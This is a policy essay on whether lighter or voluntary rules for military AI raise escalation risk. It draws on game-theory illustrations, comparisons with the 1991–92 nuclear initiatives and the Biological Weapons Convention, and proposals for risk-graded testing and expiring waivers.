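Inspectors can't yet verify what a rival's targeting software will do, so most limits on military AI depend on each state's own rules and promises. How much this reliance raises the risk of escalation depends largely on who is harmed when a weapon fails. An army that expects a weapon rushed into service to harm its own troops has a reason to test it, so a voluntary rule may be enough. If the harm falls mostly on a rival or on civilians, both sides face competitive pressure to hurry, and a promise that nobody can check will do little to slow them.

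Nobody appears to have measured how a change in military AI rules affects escalation. The evidence consists of arguments, simple models and the record of earlier arms agreements.

### Would caution weaken deterrence?

Advocates of lighter rules argue that adopting military AI quickly can prevent wars. If China's leaders believed that AI had given their forces a temporary advantage, they might attack while it lasted. On this view, keeping up would then do more for peace than further testing. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how rival states' plans for "intelligentized warfare" push US forces to adopt AI faster to keep their deterrent credible.

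Both American parties have made this argument. When Biden issued NSM-25 in October 2024, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for the United States to deploy AI faster than its rivals while managing the risks (The Japan Times, 2024). Hegseth went further in January 2026, ranking the danger of delay above that of imperfect alignment. A later strategy for warships and Marine Corps units repeats his ranking, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

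*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, explains how speed might help. China moves civilian AI into its forces through state-directed projects, competitions and contracts. The Pentagon lacks that central control, but it could still get ahead by being quicker to learn and to replace what doesn't work.

A weapon deters only if the other side believes it works. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung list earlier military technologies that fell short of expectations. During the Vietnam War, General William Westmoreland expected electronic sensors to transform the battlefield, but the Viet Cong found simple countermeasures. After the 1991 Gulf War, Congress's auditors found no support for the claim that one laser-guided bomb destroyed one target. The coalition had used an average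 of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. Supporters of rapid deployment could reply that armies should field weapons early because combat exposes such problems.

Testing also doesn't have to put an army further and further behind. If every new version spends ten weeks in testing, the troops are always ten weeks behind, but the gap doesn't grow. One could reply, following FPRI's argument, that engineers learn from use, so delaying one version also delays the lessons for the next. This is convincing for front-line drones but less so for missile-warning software, because engineers have no real attacks to learn from in peacetime.

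A rapid build-up could frighten a rival into acting. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, explain that if AI seems to favour attackers, each side fears that waiting will give the other the advantage. They also cite research linking arms races between established rivals to a markedly higher probability of war.

But they also give reasons for doubt. Cheap drones have made massed armoured assaults ruinously expensive in Ukraine, which suggests that the technology may favour defenders. Some of the spending may also be ordinary modernisation rather than a race. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the effect on great-power war is "genuinely open". Their conclusion counts against anyone who is sure that racing either causes wars or deters them.

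### Delays that cost lives

Hegseth also appeals to the needs of soldiers already under attack. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Vincent describes the Pentagon's approval processes for counter-drone weapons as historically lengthy, and a base waiting for such a weapon may lose people the weapon would have saved.

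Whether to wait depends on the weapon and the place. Suppose a counter-drone weapon would save four soldiers a month and a full test takes three months, so that waiting costs 12 lives. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a deadly flaw that the test would find:

| Where the army uses the weapon | Deaths if the flaw exists | Expected deaths from skipping the test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
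| A remote base | 40 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | Field it now |
| Near an airport, where it could hit an airliner | 150 | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | Test first |

These invented figures leave out escalation. If early use near a disputed border also had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed 10,000 people, it would add 100 expected deaths, and testing would be better even for the remote base.

Nobody can estimate that 1% with any confidence. People who want weapons fielded faster can therefore reasonably object that a reviewer could justify any delay by imagining a bad enough war, while real soldiers die waiting. But leaving the risk out is also a guess, because it treats the risk as zero. The Pentagon already requires officials to record the risk of inaction when they delay a counter-drone weapon. It could also require them to record the risk of acting too soon, including how a neighbouring state might interpret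 a mistake.

### Do armed forces need a law to make them test?

Soldiers fight beside their own weapons, so they have good reason to want reliable ones. Kempkey and colleagues note that war could make leaders more cautious about unpredictable AI, because a failure could be politically or militarily devastating. They also think it plausible that developers could make AI safer without making it slower or less capable. If so, an army would have little to gain from skipping safety work.

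An army has an interest in reliability, but the people who make the decisions don't always share it. For example, nobody corrected the Patriot's known fault. Hegseth's Department of War strategy creates incentives to adopt AI. His chief digital and AI officer ranks many AI projects by speed and impact, and officials may adjust the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

Abou-Elias and Hartung conclude that the Pentagon measures success by the rate of adoption rather than reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But software that finds twice as many real targets would score well on that measure even if it also mistook a few more civilian vehicles for targets.

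Defenders of lighter rules could answer that professional soldiers take guidance seriously even when it isn't binding. KJZZ reported that most of the ten teams in the GAO's review had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 tenets. This suggests that voluntary guidance has some effect, but it is weaker evidence that teams would keep following it when a commander wanted the weapon quickly.

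### Rivals that ignore the rules

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. Operators directed the drone towards the station and its AI then selected the target, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). Specialists who examined the wreckage believe the software recognised propane tanks. Opponents of binding rules can reasonably ask why the United States should accept limits on autonomous weapons if Russia uses them this way.

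No treaty on autonomous weapons bound Russia, so the strike doesn't show that Russia would break one. If the station had no military use, attacking it was already illegal, which suggests another prohibition might not have helped.

The argument is also stronger against bans that would give a rival a military advantage than against a testing requirement, because testing helps an army whatever its rival does.

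### Promises that governments can make quickly

States can make a voluntary promise quickly because it requires no treaty conference and usually no vote in a legislature. Dozens of states joined the Political Declaration in under two years, while the CCW has yet to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. A promise can also spread good practice, since a small army that wants to use AI responsibly but has never tested an AI system could copy its larger allies.

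Governments can make voluntary promises quickly, but a new government can abandon them just as quickly. Supporters can reply that a modest promise kept for five years is better than a treaty that is never signed. That seems right when the alternative is no agreement at all, but a government may also use a voluntary declaration as an excuse not to negotiate anything stronger.

### Harm that falls on somebody else

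The Zaporizhzhia strike also supports the case for binding rules. The people who died were Ukrainian civilians, and the Russian army bore none of that harm, whether or not the software chose the target its operators wanted. An army that skips a test gets its weapon sooner, while a neighbouring state bears much of the risk that the weapon strays over the border. If a war follows, other countries that had no say in the decision to skip the test may suffer too.

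Defenders of lighter rules answer that commanders are already responsible for what they do with AI. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz each assess NSPM-11, and Horowitz finds more continuity than change in it. He thinks the memo is right to keep people responsible and accountable, as Biden's memorandum did.

Accountability of this kind works best for unlawful attacks. A lawful attack can also widen a war, but there may be no offence to punish. A rule requiring planners to consider the enemy's likely reaction beforehand would address this gap. Annett and Giordano make a similar recommendation, that planning and wargames should account for how AI changes each side's perception of threats, the options its commanders notice and the speed of decisions.

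### Rules that a successor can rewrite

Trump ended the detailed safeguards of NSM-25 with one signature, and a later president could end NSPM-11 the same way. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law. These include its testing and accountability mechanisms, and the revised rules on autonomous weapons once the Pentagon issues them. He also wants Congress to fund independent evaluation.

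Writing the revised Directive 3000.09 into law would be risky because nobody outside the Pentagon has seen it. If it turns out to be weak, a statute could keep its weaknesses in place for years. Defenders of internal policy would also argue that Congress can't keep up with the technology.

Horowitz points to a growing concern that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets. In that case, a statute would help only if members of Congress enforced it.

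### A game between two rivals

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how competition can reward early fielding. Two states each have a new AI weapon and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test it fully or field it early. Fielding early adds 1 to a state's score, because it has the weapon sooner, and takes 2 from its rival's score, because the rival is less secure. Each state scores 0 if both test fully and 1 − 2 = −1 if both field early.

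The table shows one state's score. In its last row, untested weapons also harm their own user, for example by shooting down friendly aircraft, which lowers that side's score by another 2.

| This state's choice | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 0 | −2 |
| Field early, with no harm to the user | +1 | −1 |
| Field early, with harm to the user | −1 | −3 |

If untested weapons don't harm their user, fielding early is better by 1 whether the rival tests (+1 instead of 0) or fields early (−1 instead of −2). Both states therefore field early and score −1, although each would score 0 if both tested. If untested weapons harm their user by 2 points, full testing is better by 1 whether the rival tests (0 instead of −1) or fields early (−2 instead of −3). Both states then test, even without an agreement. Testing becomes the better choice when the harm to the user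 exceeds the 1 point gained from having the weapon sooner.

If both states promise to test but neither can check on the other, every number in the table stays the same. A state that would have gained by fielding early without the promise still gains by breaking it, while a state that would have tested anyway loses nothing by keeping it. An observer might then credit the promise for testing that would have happened without it.

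A promise changes the scores only if breaking it can bring a penalty. If the chance of getting caught is *p* and the penalty is *F*, early fielding is no longer advantageous when *p* × *F* is greater than 1. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed 2, and with a 10% chance it must exceed 10. If there is no chance of getting caught, no penalty is large enough. Making a promise legally binding may raise the penalty, while verification raises the chance of getting caught.

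Real rivals also meet more than once. A state that fields early might gain 1 now but lose 1 in every later round, because its rival stops testing too. If both expect more than one later round on average, fielding early loses a state more than it gains, even without a treaty. But this restrains them only if each can see whether the other is testing, which is difficult with software.

### Which version is closer to reality

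The answer probably depends on the weapon. An air-defence system that operates among friendly aircraft can easily kill people on its own side, as the Patriot did. A one-way attack drone far inside enemy territory is much less likely to do so. An army that buys both is therefore more likely to test the air-defence system voluntarily.

Several facts would help to place a particular weapon:

- how often untested versions fail, and who is nearby when they do
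- how long a proper test takes, compared with how long the weapon's advantage lasts
- whether the side that fields the weapon first gains a lasting advantage
- whether safety work makes the weapon slower or less capable.

Kempkey and colleagues list similar uncertainties, including whether leaders at war prefer predictable systems to more capable ones. Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts, because governments will race if both think, even wrongly, that being first is decisive.

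The game also treats each state as one person, but an official's incentives can differ from the state's. An official may get credit for delivering a weapon early and never be held responsible for a fault that kills a pilot two years later, which gives officials a reason to rush testing that would benefit the state. A binding domestic rule could correct this without the rival's agreement, and it would make the state stronger. For weapons whose faults mostly harm others, a domestic rule alone leaves the state militarily worse off if the rival fields early (−2 instead of −1 in the table), so governments will be reluctant to adopt one unless the rival does the same.

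### The nuclear reductions of 1991–92

The end of the Cold War is the best example of quick, voluntary restraint. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992. Sokov's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons (TNW)* describes the result as an informal regime based on parallel declarations.

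In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter (2018) credit the initiatives with deep reductions and point out that governments can take such steps without legislative approval. The Soviet Union reportedly brought all its nuclear weapons back to Russia. Their return probably mattered more than the exact number destroyed, because the country broke up within three months of Bush's speech.

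Because the initiatives included no inspections, it is still unclear how fully Russia kept its side. The United States alleges that Russia has not met all its promises to destroy weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Yet the association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that a US review found Russia in compliance. The allegation and the review may date from different years. Estimates of how many warheads Russia kept also vary. One that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites put the total at about 5,390, with about 2,000 deployed.

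The initiatives worked as well as they did largely because both sides wanted to get rid of these weapons. Soviet leaders had reason to fear losing control of warheads scattered across a collapsing state. Germany's reunification had removed much of the United States' reason for keeping short-range weapons in Europe. Keeping the weapons had become dangerous for their owners, as in the version of the game where early fielding harms the user. Military AI is different because governments are competing to acquire it.

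### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is legally binding. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme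 in 1992.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. American officials thought them unpredictable and of little military value to a country with nuclear weapons. The treaty was therefore not a major cause of American restraint, and it didn't restrain the Soviet Union.

### Did legal force or verification do the work?

Neither the 1991–92 reductions nor the Biological Weapons Convention had inspections, so comparing them can't show what inspections achieve. Adding the 1987 missile treaty to the comparison helps because it did have inspections.

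| Commitment | Legally binding? | Inspections? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions of 1991–92 | No | No | Deep cuts, with lasting doubts about how much Russia destroyed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for years |
| 1987 missile treaty | Yes | Yes, until 2001 | Both sides destroyed their missiles; in 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating it |

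Both governments wanted the cuts of 1991–92 and made them without a legally binding agreement or verification. The Soviet biological programme continued even though a binding treaty banned it. Verification seems to matter most when a government expects to gain by cheating. The alleged Russian violation of the missile treaty came after inspections ended, which fits this explanation, but three cases are too few to prove it.

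Relations between the governments also matter. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), which reviews more than 35 years of US assessments, the history of Soviet and Russian breaches reflects changes in relations between the countries. An agreement made during a friendly period may therefore be less reliable than it looks.

A treaty that required states to test military AI but allowed no verification would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention. States would comply if they wanted to test anyway, but probably not if fielding the AI early gave them an advantage. Rules on visible behaviour are more likely to work because a rival can detect a breach.

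The evidence supports binding rules within a country more strongly than it supports an unverified treaty between rivals, because domestic rules are easier to enforce. Congress can demand documents, send auditors and withhold money, so the chance of catching an official who skips a test is well above zero. A statute then adds a penalty that an internal memo lacks.

### Rules graded by risk

A government doesn't have to choose between strict rules for everything and light rules for everything. It could set safeguards according to the worst plausible result of a mistake, as in this illustration:

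| Worst plausible mistake | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| An inconvenience that is easy to correct | Software that schedules truck repairs | The developer's own tests and a record of errors |
| Deaths in an area the army controls | A weapon that defends a base against drones | Standard tests of every version, with limits on where and when forces use it |
| Something that another state could see as an attack | A long-range armed drone near a border, or missile-warning software | Independent tests, senior approval and a plan for notifying the other state |

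Such a scheme partly addresses the complaint about delay, because most military software would pass quickly. But somebody has to decide which level applies, and a programme manager in a hurry will prefer a low one. An independent office could make those decisions or at least check a sample of them.

Whether lighter rules make escalation more likely also depends on how they measure risk. Small Wars Journal suggests that the update to Directive 3000.09 may relax its standards for non-lethal or lower-risk uses and stay strict about lethal ones. This would make more sense for protecting civilians than for preventing escalation. Jamming a nuclear power's early-warning radar kills nobody, but that country could see it as the start of a nuclear attack.

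### Fast approval with mandatory testing

Deadlines for reviewers don't have to weaken the test. For example, officials might have 30 days to answer a request, but their silence would not count as approval, and no weapon could reach troops without passing the test. Small Wars Journal observes that NSPM-11 assumes speed and safety can be pursued in parallel. That is possible if testers start work while engineers are still building the system and if a failed test keeps the system from reaching troops.

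The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making benchmarks a permanent part of military testing. Benchmarks are standard tasks with a fixed scoring method, so testers can run them on every new version of a system and compare the results. But developers may learn to raise a system's scores without improving its performance in the field, so testers would need to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.

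An army could also field a weapon in stages, starting with a few units in places where a mistake would do limited damage. Over 300 missions, a fault that occurs once in 100 missions has about a 95% chance of appearing (1 − 0.99^300), while one that occurs once in 10,000 has about a 3% chance. Staged fielding therefore catches common faults quickly but can't replace tests designed to provoke rare ones, including those that might start a war.

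Independence is the hardest part of testing to combine with speed. National Law Review reports that the Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. This could produce results sooner, but the command would be judging weapons it wanted to use. Congress could let the command run the tests but require an outside team to approve the test plan and see all the data.

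### Statutes with expiry dates

One objection to a testing law is that it would go out of date. Congress could address this by giving the law an expiry date, so that members would have to review it every few years as technology changes. But if they failed to agree, the safeguard would disappear without anyone voting to remove it. The federal ban on assault weapons ended this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it.

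Making the safeguard permanent and letting only the exceptions expire would be safer. NSPM-11 does this on a small scale by setting a one-year limit on exceptions to its rule on ending suppliers' contracts. The same limit would suit a waiver of weapons testing, perhaps with a shorter period in wartime. The naval strategy that The Decoder describes would have an "AI War Council" approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. If each change lapsed after 90 days unless a named official renewed it, the peacetime rule would return by default.
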